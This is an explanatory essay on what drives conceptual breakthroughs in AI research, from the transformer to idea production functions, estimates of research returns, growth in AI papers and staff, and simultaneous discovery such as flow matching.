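# Conceptual breakthroughs in AI research: how growth in researchers, compute, data and training environments drives them, and whether they can be predicted

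## What a conceptual unlock is and why progress may depend on it

A conceptual breakthrough in artificial intelligence (AI), or conceptual unlock, is a new idea that makes possible gains that existing methods could not practically achieve. The standard example is the transformer, a network design that a team mostly at Google published in 2017 and that most language models still use. On one view, AI progress needs a continuing supply of such ideas, and that supply depends on how many people work on research and how much computing power, data and practice tasks for models they have. If this view is right, anyone who can forecast those inputs can predict something about future ideas.

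### The transformer

Before 2017, the leading translation systems were recurrent neural networks. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training tunes to make its outputs more accurate. A recurrent network reads a sentence one word at a time and keeps a running summary. Each new summary depends on the previous one and the current word, so no step can begin until the one before it has finished. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) identified this as the basic constraint. Other researchers had reduced the computation recurrent networks needed, but the steps within each training example still had to run in sequence. With long texts, memory limits also restricted how many examples a machine could process in parallel.

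Their design drops the running summary and relies on an operation called attention. For each word the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the word's query with the key of every word in the sentence, converts the match scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Here Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values of all the words, softmax converts scores into weights, and dₖ is the length of a key. All the comparisons can happen at once. For a sentence of n words, a recurrent layer needs a number of sequential steps proportional to n, while an attention layer needs a fixed number and connects any two words directly. But the number of comparisons grows with the square of n, so attention takes less computation than recurrence only when the sentence is shorter than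 the list of numbers that represents each word, as it nearly always was in translation.

On a standard English-to-German test, the smaller of two transformers scored 27.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. It beat the previous best score of 26.36, set by several networks working together, using about one twenty-third as much training computation. The larger transformer scored 28.4. On English-to-French, the smaller model scored 38.1, below the older systems, but the larger one set a single-model record of 41.8 after training for three and a half days on eight graphics processors (GPUs).

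Translation scores don't show whether a bigger recurrent network would have caught up with the transformer. Kaplan and colleagues came closer to an answer in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), where they trained transformers and LSTMs, the usual kind of recurrent network, on the same text and compared them across a range of sizes. The LSTMs did as well on words near the start of a passage, but could not match the transformers on later words, where a prediction can draw on more of the preceding text. This suggests that making recurrent networks bigger was a poor way to match transformers, though it doesn't prove that no recurrent network of any size could.

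The Transformer built on existing work, and it took many people to turn the idea behind it into a working model. Researchers already used attention, but almost always together with a recurrent network. "Attention Is All You Need" showed that the recurrent network could be removed. Other groups were working on the same bottleneck with convolutional networks, in which linking two words takes more operations the further apart they are. The paper's note on contributions credits Jakob Uszkoreit with proposing to replace recurrent networks with attention, and Niki Parmar with building and tuning "countless model variants".

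### How a language model is made, and what goes into research

Developers make a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, they train the network to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. After each prediction, the training program slightly adjusts the parameters to make the correct token more likely, repeating this trillions of times. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better.

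Reinforcement learning (RL) comes after pretraining. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the research company Safe Superintelligence, described a simple form of it in Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025). The model is given a problem and may take thousands of steps of thought or action before it produces a solution. A grader scores the solution, and training uses that one score to adjust every step that led to it. In this simple form, the model learns nothing until it has finished an attempt. The task, the setting in which the model acts and the automatic grader together make up an RL environment. Sutskever said that developers did not have to choose which data to use for pretraining, because they used all of it. With RL they have to choose what to train on, and he had heard that every company has teams that only build new environments.

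Research is the search for better ways of doing all this, and it has its own inputs. Researchers' labour includes thinking of ideas and the engineering needed to try them. Experiment compute is the computing power used for those trials, rather than for training the final model or serving users. New datasets and RL environments let researchers try things the old ones did not allow. AI labour, meaning models that write code and run experiments, is the newest input.

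Popular accounts often give a different list. Henshall (2023), in *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down*, contrasts the view that three inputs, compute, data and algorithms, drive AI progress predictably with the common belief that it depends on unpredictable flashes of insight. All three are inputs to a model, but algorithms differ from the other two because a company can't order a better algorithm the way it can order more chips. It can only pay for people and experiments that may produce one. So a forecast of AI progress that takes better algorithms as given assumes that they will arrive predictably, which is the point in dispute.

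### Unlocks, refinements and spending

The transformer paper contains a conceptual unlock, along with examples of refinement and scaling, which the term should exclude. Removing recurrence was the unlock. Dividing the match scores by √dₖ was a refinement, because dot-product attention already existed and the division fixed its poor performance when keys were long. Going from the smaller model to the larger one was scaling. It took seven times the computation and raised the BLEU score for English-to-German translation by 1.1 points, with no new principle.

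Spending on a known method also has a predictable return. Scaling laws are fitted curves that relate a model's performance to its parameters, data and compute. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) says they give practitioners "predictive power" over how much increasing each one will improve performance. Nobody has a comparable curve for ideas that have not been discovered yet.

It is not always clear whether an advance counts as a conceptual unlock. Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur who writes about AI, requires a major breakthrough to be a fundamentally new technique and not just an impressive new model, but also allows, in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (2025), that some apparent breakthroughs may come from small improvements that together cross an unnoticed threshold. From outside, such a jump could look just like an unlock. Sutskever counts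 the decision to scale as an idea in its own right, and describes the big breakthrough of pretraining as the realisation that the recipe was good. Whether an idea was an unlock also depends partly on when one asks, because "practical cost" changes over time, and a gain that is out of reach for an old method this year may be merely expensive in five years, once chips are cheaper.

### The argument in four premises

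Laid out step by step, with the evidence that would count against each step, the argument runs as follows.

1. **Each method runs into limits.** The case for this is partly the recurrent network and partly data. In March 2023 Sutskever thought the data situation "still quite good", according to Henshall; by November 2025 he was telling Patel that pretraining data is "very clearly finite". A method whose returns held up as spending grew a thousandfold, or whose shortages money could always fix, would count against the premise.
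2. **Going further takes new ideas.** A long run of large gains from bigger versions of existing recipes, including gains on the weaknesses that critics called fundamental, would count against it.
3. **Ideas arrive faster when research inputs grow.** The damaging evidence would be a period in which the number of researchers and the compute for experiments multiplied while important ideas came no faster.
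4. **Research inputs are growing.** Flat research budgets, a fall in hiring or a shortage of chips for experiments would count against this one, which is the easiest of the four to check.

From these premises it should follow that breakthroughs will continue, but not how often they will come or what they will be. The third premise is also safe only if other things stay equal. Newman points out that larger budgets and help from AI should speed research up, while more complex systems and the loss of easy gains should slow it down. If each new idea is harder to find than the last, inputs have to grow just to keep the pace steady.

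Inputs can also grow without a matching growth in effort on ideas. Sutskever complained to Patel that scaling "sucked out all the air in the room", so everyone did the same thing and the world ended up with more companies than ideas. If he is right, ideas could be scarce despite a decade of growth in money and staff. That would show that people had counted the wrong inputs more than it would refute the third premise.

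### Whether going further takes new ideas

The second premise attracts the most disagreement, although the disputants are closer together than their slogans suggest.

In early 2025, before the public release of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, Newman sketched a slow and a fast path to AI that could replace people at more than 95 per cent of economic activity. The slow path was the slowest he could argue for, and he did not offer it as a prediction. On that path, simply enlarging models and datasets, which drove progress from 2018 to 2023, yields less and less. Reasoning models keep improving, but mainly on self-contained tasks with clear right answers. Getting past that limit requires further breakthroughs "on the scale of transformers and reasoning models", which come only every few years. The fast path also includes a few major breakthroughs, probably in letting models learn continuously and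 in giving them working notes and other knowledge outside their parameters. The two paths differ in how soon the breakthroughs come and how much AI speeds up the search for them.

Sutskever told Patel that 2012 to 2020 was roughly an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and that the field was now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". Pretraining had given companies a low-risk way to invest, because adding compute and data produced a better model, whereas research offers no such assurance. But he thought current models generalise far worse than people do because of a fault in how they learn, so he did not believe that a further hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

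Two days after the first press reports, Sutskever clarified that scaling current methods would keep producing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025). Many readers had taken him to mean that scaling was over. His narrower claim is harder to refute because it is compatible with continued improvement. The only strong evidence against it would be a model that learns as efficiently as a person and was built only by scaling up current methods.

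Sutskever has also founded a company on this view, but outsiders can't yet judge whether he is right. In July 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA (2026) announced that it would invest in the company, Safe Superintelligence, and increase its computing power tenfold, after a rare look at its unpublished work. Sutskever said that the company had "research that is worthy of scaling up". The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab* (2026) quoted him as saying that the research focuses on "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions". SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) noted that the company had not yet released any notable models or papers. NVIDIA's confidence is some evidence that Sutskever is right, though NVIDIA also sells the chips. The deal does show that a lab founded on the need for new ideas still expects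 to need a great deal of compute to prove that one works.

People often cite Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, on the opposite side. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods using computation are the most effective in the end, by a large margin. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers first tried to build in human knowledge of the subject. This helped for a while, but the gains levelled off, and methods based on search or learning from data overtook this approach as computing became cheaper.

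Someone can accept all of Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" and still accept the second premise, because the essay leaves room for new ideas. Sutton bases the lesson partly on the observation that "breakthrough progress eventually arrives" from approaches that scale up search and learning, and somebody has to invent those approaches. He thinks the ideas that last are the ones that keep improving as computation grows, and he objects to ideas that encode human expertise. The transformer fits this view rather well. It gave up the built-in processing of text in order, and in exchange it could use parallel hardware fully.

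Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, comes closer to denying the premise. He argued in early 2025 that people imagine AI progress as a series of huge intellectual breakthroughs, when a lot of it is closer to engineering, in which models get better because developers do much more of the same. His main example is the step from OpenAI's GPT-2 to GPT-4, where the largest factor was applying far more computation to the same techniques. He seems right about that step, and it is a counterexample to the strong version of the premise, that every large gain needs a new idea.

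It counts less against the weaker claim that progress eventually stalls without a conceptual unlock. Todd himself traces deep learning to conceptual insights from the 1970s and 1980s that needed more data and computing power than was then available. He also describes the use of RL to teach models to reason as a new paradigm, which took off in 2024 just as many people were saying that progress had stalled. It had not seemed to work before 2023 because models made too many errors per step to reach right answers through long chains of reasoning, which left nothing to reinforce. On this account, bigger models made the idea workable, and the idea then gave developers something new to spend on, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from each.

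Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, put rough numbers on the division in a comment on Newman's post in early 2025. He attributed about two fifths of past progress in frontier language models to higher spending on training runs, one fifth to better hardware (more computation per dollar) and two fifths to better algorithms (more capability per unit of computation). Since the three factors multiply, the fractions make most sense as shares of growth on a logarithmic scale. If the three together had produced a 100,000-fold improvement, spending would account for a factor of 100, hardware for 10 and algorithms for 100.

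Greenblatt called the split very rough and didn't show how he derived it, so it is only limited evidence. If it is right, three fifths of past progress came from using more compute, which supports Todd's view. The other two fifths, the algorithmic share, is an upper limit on what unlocks contributed directly, because it also includes every small refinement. Greenblatt attributed the algorithmic share to two inputs, compute for experiments and the labour of researchers and engineers. He thought it plausible, though somewhat unlikely, that compute limits progress so much that even a great increase in labour would barely speed it up.

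## How research inputs become ideas: the production function

Economists have a formula for the third premise, that ideas arrive faster when research inputs grow. They developed this formula, called an idea production function, to explain how whole economies grow. Nobody can count ideas directly, so researchers measure the stock of ideas by what it makes possible. For AI, the usual measure is software efficiency, written A. When A doubles, the same computing power does twice as much. The research input, written F, combines everything that goes into the search for new ideas.

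### Building the formula

In the simplest version, ideas come in proportion to effort, and each idea raises efficiency by some percentage:

growth rate of A = θ × F

Here θ is a constant that sets the scale. A team of fixed size keeps efficiency growing at the same percentage rate forever, and doubling the team doubles the rate. The economist Paul Romer's 1990 growth model works this way. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) uses a version with two corrections.

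One correction gives F an exponent, λ, because people who work at the same time partly repeat each other's work. For example, tripling the number of groups working on the bottleneck in recurrent networks before 2017 would probably not have produced three advances comparable to the transformer. If λ is 0.5, doubling the research input multiplies the growth rate by only 1.4.

The other correction is for difficulty. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements early, so the same effort yields a smaller percentage gain as efficiency rises. The exponent β measures how quickly this happens:

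growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × F^λ

If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that a given effort can sustain. If β is 0, ideas never get harder to find, in the sense that the same effort keeps producing the same percentage gains. When β is between 0 and 1, earlier discoveries still help researchers add more efficiency in absolute terms, but not enough to keep percentage growth constant.

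Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, defends this formula in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). It argues that easy ideas come first and that each idea improves software by a percentage, so steady progress should need exponentially growing effort. Its evidence is mostly indirect. For example, the costs of transistors and solar panels fell by a fairly steady percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. Forethought considers the formula more plausible than the main alternatives, but also one of the more likely places for a mistake that would overturn its analysis.

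### Steady growth and the returns parameter

Suppose research inputs grow at a constant rate for a long time. If efficiency grows too fast, the difficulty term falls faster than the effort term rises, and progress slows. If efficiency grows too slowly, the opposite happens. Growth settles where the two effects cancel:

β × (growth rate of A) = λ × (growth rate of F)

Dividing by β gives the steady-state growth rate of efficiency, which is λ/β times the growth rate of inputs. The ratio λ/β is the returns parameter, r. These growth rates are continuous, so r becomes an exponent when growth is expressed as a yearly multiple. If inputs grow by a factor of 1.5 each year, efficiency grows by a factor of 1.5^r each year.

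If r is 1.2 and inputs grow 50 per cent a year, efficiency grows by a factor of 1.5^1.2, or about 1.63, each year and doubles every 17 months. If input growth halves to 25 per cent, the yearly factor eventually falls to 1.25^1.2, or about 1.31, and efficiency doubles every 31 months.

The slowdown is not immediate, because researchers still have the larger budget that earlier growth built up. Jones derives how long it takes for growth to move halfway from its old rate, g₀, to its new steady rate, g*:

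half-life = ln((g₀ + g*) / g₀) / (β × g*)

In the example, the half-life is about two years if λ is 1 and about four years if λ is 0.5. So r determines the long-run growth rate, but calculating how quickly growth approaches that rate also requires λ or β.

A one-off cut in research inputs delays progress but doesn't permanently slow it, unlike a lasting fall in input growth. If a funder halves inputs once and then lets them grow at 50 per cent a year again, efficiency growth dips and then recovers to its old rate. Progress ends up about 1.7 years behind where it would have been, which is the time inputs take to double. If inputs stop growing, progress continues but keeps slowing. With λ at 1, the growth rate of efficiency halves after about two and a half years, and the next halving takes twice as long.

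Forethought defines r slightly differently, as the number of times software doubles for each doubling of *cumulative* research. When λ is 1 the production function solves to

A^β = A₀^β + βθ × (total research since the start)

so once the starting level A₀ has become negligible, doubling the total raises efficiency by a factor of 2^(1/β), which is 2^r. For other values of λ the two definitions still agree under steady exponential growth, because the running total then grows as fast as the yearly flow.

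In the cumulative version, r determines how much more research each doubling of efficiency takes than the last. With r = 1, each doubling takes twice as much, and with r = 1.2 it takes about 1.8 times as much. In one of Forethought's toy examples, successive doublings require 2, 6 and 18 papers, each three times as many as the last, which corresponds in the long run to an r of about 0.63.

An r of 1 is a threshold only when AI systems do the research themselves. Doubling efficiency then doubles the number of researchers that fixed hardware can run, so progress accelerates if the next doubling needs less than twice the work. When people do the research, a field with an r of 0.8 can progress steadily as long as its inputs keep growing.

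### Combining labour and compute

F is a single number, but a lab has researchers (L) and compute for experiments (K), and the formula needs a rule for combining them. The Cobb-Douglas form multiplies them:

F = K^α × L^(1−α)

Each exponent gives the percentage rise in F from a 1 per cent rise in that input. If compute stays fixed, each extra researcher raises F by less than the one before, but F can still grow without limit.

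The constant-elasticity-of-substitution form adds a parameter, σ, for how easily one input can stand in for the other:

F = [a × K^ρ + (1−a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here a is the weight on compute. At σ = 1 the function becomes Cobb-Douglas. When σ is below 1, the scarce input limits how large F can get. The table shows what happens to F if compute stays fixed, both inputs have equal weight, and F starts at 1.

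| Ease of substitution | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 (difficult) | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| σ = 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.16 | 10 | no limit |
| σ = 2 (easy) | 4.33 | 30.3 | no limit |

In the top row, a hundredfold increase in researchers, human or artificial, doesn't quite double the research input. F then stops growing, and efficiency growth fades as it would with a frozen budget. Much of the conclusion about compute bottlenecks therefore follows from the choice of form, before any data are used. The data so far don't determine σ. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates easy substitution in one model and almost none in another.

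Newer models divide the inputs more finely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats experiment compute, the compute that runs AI researchers, and data as separate possible bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies a σ below 1 to research tasks, so the tasks only people can do hold back the rest, but it leaves out bottlenecks in experiment compute.

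Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) chose exponents for the Cobb-Douglas form in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*. In economic theory, an input's exponent equals its share of income if markets are competitive. Payroll is about 80 per cent of value added in the US research and development industry, so they set labour's exponent at 0.8 and compute's at 0.2. They then compared the formula with AI papers, patents, chess ratings, two standard benchmarks and an index they built from 8,858 combinations of task and dataset. Their formula relates output directly to inputs, with no term for growing difficulty, so it gives no estimate of r.

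The formula explained between 66 and 93 per cent of the variation in each measure over five decades, and to their credit, Douglas and Verstyuk didn't choose the exponents to produce that fit. But most rising curves fit each other fairly well, and the predicted pace was often wrong. Papers and patents doubled about every ten years over the whole period, while the benchmark index doubled every two and a half to three years. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that AI took a growing share of all computing, which their input series leaves out. NVIDIA's revenue, for example, rose from 3 per cent of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18 per cent in 2022. This explanation is plausible, but it means the series was least reliable in the decade that matters most for modern AI.

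The 0.8 figure is also an average across a broad industry. By the same reasoning, a lab that spends more on chips than on salaries would have a compute exponent above 0.5.

Compute can contribute a lot to progress despite a small exponent if it grows fast enough, so a large exponent on labour does not mean that labour drove most past progress. If compute doubles every two years and has an exponent of 0.2, output doubles every ten years even with no extra researchers. This may help to explain a survey result that seems to conflict with a large labour exponent. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), researchers estimated how much less progress there would have been in the previous decade if each of several inputs had been halved. They thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have reduced progress the most, and that halving researcher effort or progress in algorithms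 would have reduced it the least. The survey is weak evidence, though, because unexpectedly many answers were 0 or 100 per cent, which suggests that some respondents misread the question.

### Estimates from industry and software

The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from outside AI. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared the growth of various technologies with the number of researchers working on them. Its main example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

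Over forty years chip density doubled about 20 times, while the research effort needed to keep that growth rate constant doubled a little over four times. If λ is 1, β is about 4.2/20, or 0.2, and r is about 5. So ideas can get harder to find even in a field that is improving extremely fast. For the whole US economy Jones reports a β of about 3, which makes r about a third. For corn and soybeans, β is around 6 or 7.

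Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, dispute this interpretation. Bloom and colleagues infer the flow of ideas from growth, so they can't distinguish a fall in the number of ideas from a fall in how much ideas contribute to growth. Fort and colleagues separated the two using patent records for all US firms with employees. Patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose between 1977 and 2017. The increase in a firm's patents associated with a 1 per cent increase in its research spending nearly doubled, from 0.26 to 0.48 per cent. Firms with more patent growth continued to grow faster, while growth from other sources weakened.

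Patents are a poor count of important ideas, and Fort and colleagues acknowledge that unpatented ideas may matter more. Still, their distinction between the number of ideas and the effect of each one also applies to AI. If efficiency gains slowed while research effort rose, labs might be finding fewer ideas, or just as many ideas with smaller effects.

In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) give the most careful estimates for software. They added random noise to the production function and fitted it to six fields. Two of these, the US economy and the chess program Stockfish, had frequent data. For the economy they used the figures of Bloom and colleagues, and for Stockfish its measured efficiency and the number of tests developers ran each day. For the other four fields they had only an average rate of progress, so they started from a very wide range of possible values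 and used that one figure to narrow it. They measured input in those four fields by the number of people publishing papers.

| Field | Research input | Estimate of r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | Researchers | 0.25 | Standard error 0.06, if λ is above 0 |
| Stockfish | Tests per day | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
| Linear programming (a type of optimisation) | Authors | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
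| Computer vision | Authors | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, from less data | Authors | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | Authors | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |

Each range in the last four rows has a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value, but only if the formula is right and authors are the right thing to count. The common shortcut of dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of inputs can mislead. For Stockfish, it gives 55/23, or 2.4, almost three times the fitted value. The shortcut is reliable in a steady state, but a real field may not be in one.

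Forethought starts from the computer vision estimate and adjusts it upward twice. Better prompting, fine-tuning and faster running multiply the gains from better training, which might as much as double r. New capabilities that efficiency figures miss might double it again. This gives a best guess of roughly 1 to 4 for AI software. Forethought then lowers the range to about 0.5 to 2 if hardware stops growing, because past researchers had ever more compute for experiments. These adjustments are judgements, and each is about as large as the distance between the central estimate and 1.

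More data on language models has not resolved this. The estimates for vision, reinforcement learning and language models in *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* are all highly uncertain, and their range includes values above and below 1. The essay attributes this to poor measures of both research inputs and outputs.

Errors in measuring research input can change r substantially because r is a ratio. Suppose, for illustration, that a field's headcount grew 30 per cent a year, its experiment compute tripled every year, and the two had equal weight in a Cobb-Douglas F. The combined input would then nearly double each year. An r of 1.4 measured against headcount alone would fall to about 0.5 when measured against the combined input, even though the record of progress was the same. An estimate that counts only authors therefore can't show whether r is above 1 for AI research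 as a whole.

### Why the data cannot separate λ from β

If inputs and efficiency both grew at steady exponential rates, even perfect measurements would let us estimate only the ratio λ/β. A field with λ = 1 and β = 0.83 would look the same as one with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.42.

The difference appears when inputs jump. If a lab suddenly increases its research input tenfold, its rate of progress immediately rises tenfold with λ = 1 but only triples with λ = 0.5. The eventual gain is the same in both cases, about 16-fold with r = 1.2, but it takes much longer to arrive when λ = 0.5. The history of steady growth is therefore least informative about a sudden surge in research labour, which is the case forecasters now care about most.

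Real series are close to this worst case. In the US data, the correlation between the logarithms of productivity and research input is 0.974. Erdil and colleagues use the rule of thumb that a correlation of ρ multiplies the useful sample size by 1 − ρ², which is about 0.05 here. This reduces the 67 years of data to about three useful years for estimating λ and β separately.

The same data are weak evidence that inputs matter at all. If λ were zero, progress would not depend on spending. Erdil and colleagues could rule this out for Stockfish (p = 0.004) but not for the US economy (p = 0.13). Even for Stockfish, people may run more tests when the project looks promising, so good prospects could cause both the testing and the progress. Erdil and colleagues looked for an outside factor that changed the number of tests without otherwise affecting progress, but found none they could use.

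This is a serious weakness in the quantitative case for the third premise. The formula assumes that inputs matter, so fitting it to data only estimates how much. It can also fit any record perfectly if β is chosen separately for each industry and period, as Fort and colleagues point out. It is still hard to believe that AI would have progressed as fast with a tenth of the researchers and chips, but mostly because of what is known about how research works and only a little because of these regressions.

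### Smooth curves and lumpy ideas

The production function is smooth, so a small increase in research produces a small increase in efficiency. Jones also describes a version with separate steps, in which each new idea raises productivity by the same percentage and the formula determines how fast productivity rises. A smooth curve describes these steps well if they are small and frequent. But if a few conceptual breakthroughs account for most of the gain and arrive partly by chance, the curve may match the average of many possible decades without matching any decade that actually occurs.

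The chess engine Stockfish is a small example of a sudden gain. In 2020 its developers added a lightweight neural network to judge positions, and the engine's measured efficiency jumped. Normally distributed noise could not account for this jump, so Erdil and colleagues used a distribution that allows rare, very large gains. Jumps of that size were still uncommon in their simulated histories.

They also fitted the model to the first 80 per cent of the record and tested how well it predicted the rest. They deliberately chose a cut-off after the jump. With an earlier cut-off, the fitted noise would have been close to a bell curve, and such a jump would have had almost no chance under the model. A forecaster in 2019 would have had only the earlier data. The count of tests would not have helped much either, because it leaves out neural network research done elsewhere.

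Long-run data can also hide uneven progress. Douglas and Verstyuk found that the "AI winters", periods of reduced funding and stalled ideas such as 1974 to 1980, do not stand out as exceptions to their formula. But their series have only one point per decade before 2000, too few to show a six-year stall.

Efficiency may also be the wrong measure of a large unlock. Measuring the transformer's contribution to A means asking how much more compute an LSTM would need to match the transformer's performance. There may be no finite answer, since the LSTMs that Kaplan and colleagues trained did not match transformers on words late in a passage. Erdil and colleagues add that an innovation can save far more compute in large applications than in small ones, so a single number for efficiency depends on the scale at which it is measured.

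An unlock can also change how hard the next ideas are to find. In the formula, every gain makes the next one harder, but the transformer gave researchers a new design with many easy refinements left to try. Those refinements would produce a low estimate of β for the years after 2017, and using that estimate to forecast the 2030s would implicitly assume that a similar unlock arrives in time.

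## More researchers and more papers

Erdil and colleagues measured research input in computer vision and reinforcement learning by the number of people publishing papers. That number has grown, but how fast depends heavily on which people and papers one counts.

### Counting papers and people

The broadest count comes from the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field by Stanford University's institute HAI. By its count, the number of AI papers per year rose from about 102,000 in 2013 to 258,000 in 2024, but grew only 6.3 per cent in the final year.

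The leading conferences are growing much faster. NeurIPS, the largest machine learning conference, accepted 5,290 of 21,575 main-track submissions in 2025, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025). Sokolov and Kogan (2026), in *NeurIPS 2026*, report 7,896 main-track papers for 2026. ICLR, another of the three main conferences, received 4,955 submissions for 2023 and 19,797 for 2026, according to a forum user called root in *Record-Breaking Submissions*.

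Some frontier labs have grown faster still. During 2023, Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300 and OpenAI from 375 to 770, according to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to figures from its registration filing reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026).

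| Count | Period | Start | End | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI papers worldwide | 2013 to 2024 | 102,000 | 258,000 | 9% |
| Papers accepted at NeurIPS | 2025 to 2026 | 5,290 | 7,896 | 49% |
| Submissions to ICLR | 2023 to 2026 | 4,955 | 19,797 | 59% |
| Anthropic employees | End of 2024 to September 2026 | 940 | 5,300 | 169% |

For the same growth in efficiency, the estimated returns parameter r is about a twelfth as large when research input is measured by Anthropic's staff rather than by AI papers.

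None of these figures is a count of AI researchers. Anthropic's includes sales, legal and support staff. Its personnel costs are no better a guide, because almost three quarters of their nearly sixfold rise in a year was stock-based pay. Stanford HAI also reports 220,520 individual authors and inventors in the United States and about 523,000 across 21 countries, but that count leaves out China, which publishes more AI papers than any other country.

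Paper counts depend on the definition of AI. Stanford HAI classifies 40.9 per cent of computer science papers in 2024 as AI. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same database with a different classification and puts the share for 2025 at more than 55 per cent.

A larger problem is that much of the research behind leading models is never published. Companies wrote 11.5 per cent of AI papers in 2024 but made 87 of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI lists for 2025. Of those 95 models, 80 were released without their training code. The number of company papers among the 100 most-cited AI papers also fell, from 19 in 2022 to 6 in 2024. It seems more likely that companies published fewer of their good ideas than that they had fewer.

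Language models, by contrast, raise the number of papers by making them quicker to write. *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi et al., 2025) found that scientists who began using the models produced 24 to 89 per cent more manuscripts, depending on their field and background. More fluent writing also stopped being a sign of better work. So some of the recent growth in submissions comes from faster writing rather than more research.

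### How more people could find more

The simplest mechanism is parallel search. Suppose each of n researchers has an independent chance p of finding a particular idea this year. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each researcher independently has a one in a thousand chance of finding an idea, 10 researchers have a 1 per cent chance that at least one of them finds it, 100 have about 10 per cent, 1,000 have 63 per cent and 2,000 have 86 per cent. Extra researchers therefore help most with ideas that are still very unlikely to be found, which presumably include most conceptual breakthroughs.

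The weak point is the assumption of independence. If everyone works within one approach, and there is only a 30 per cent chance that the approach can lead to the idea, adding researchers cannot raise the odds of finding it above 30 per cent. The same limit would apply to thousands of AI agents running on one model if they all favoured the same kinds of idea.

A larger field also supports narrower specialists. The transformer team already divided up the work, and a modern lab can employ people who only write GPU code or filter data. The economist Benjamin Jones argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009) that specialisation is partly forced on researchers because, as knowledge accumulates, each person can master a smaller part of it and has to rely on a team for the rest. Specialisation may make a breakthrough less likely when it requires one person to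 see a connection between distant parts of the field.

A larger field might also include more exceptional people. If research talent followed a bell curve and newcomers were random draws, the best of 1,000 researchers would be about 3.2 standard deviations above average, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. That is a modest gain for ten times the people, although a small difference in talent could make a large difference to output. But newcomers are not random draws, because some of the most talented people would have joined when the field was small and unfashionable, as the pioneers of deep learning did.

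### Simultaneous discovery

If ideas depend mainly on the state of a field, several people should often find the same one at about the same time. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and natural selection. *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (Merton, 1961) reported on 264 such cases that Merton had examined with Elinor Barber. Of these, 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, and the rest had four to nine.

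Merton argued that multiple discovery is the normal pattern. He thought that when only one discoverer is known, publication had often stopped others who were close behind. This is plausible, and scientists do race to publish, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because any case with one known discoverer can be explained this way.

AI has a well-documented recent example in flow matching, a method of training models that turn random noise into images. An older family of models did this by following a differential equation from noise to image, but developers had to solve the equation repeatedly during training, which was slow. The new method avoids that. In its simplest form, the training program takes some noise x₀ and a real image x₁, and picks a random point between them:

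xₜ = (1 − t) x₀ + t x₁

The network sees the mixture xₜ and the time t, and learns to predict the direction from noise to image, x₁ − x₀.

Three groups posted versions of this idea within a month: Liu and colleagues at the University of Texas on 7 September 2022, Albergo and Vanden-Eijnden at New York University on 30 September, and Lipman and colleagues, mostly at Meta, on 6 October. Lipman's group acknowledged the other two as concurrent work. All three built on the same recent advances, including the discovery that diffusion models, then the leading image generators, could also run as differential equations. If any one of the groups had not existed, the idea would probably have appeared only weeks later.

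No other group is known to have posted essentially the same design as the transformer in 2017, so nobody can say whether its absence would have delayed the field by months or years.

Multiple discovery also shows that researchers duplicate work. Three teams developed flow matching when one would have been enough. The duplication was not all wasted, because the versions differed in useful ways and each made the others more credible.

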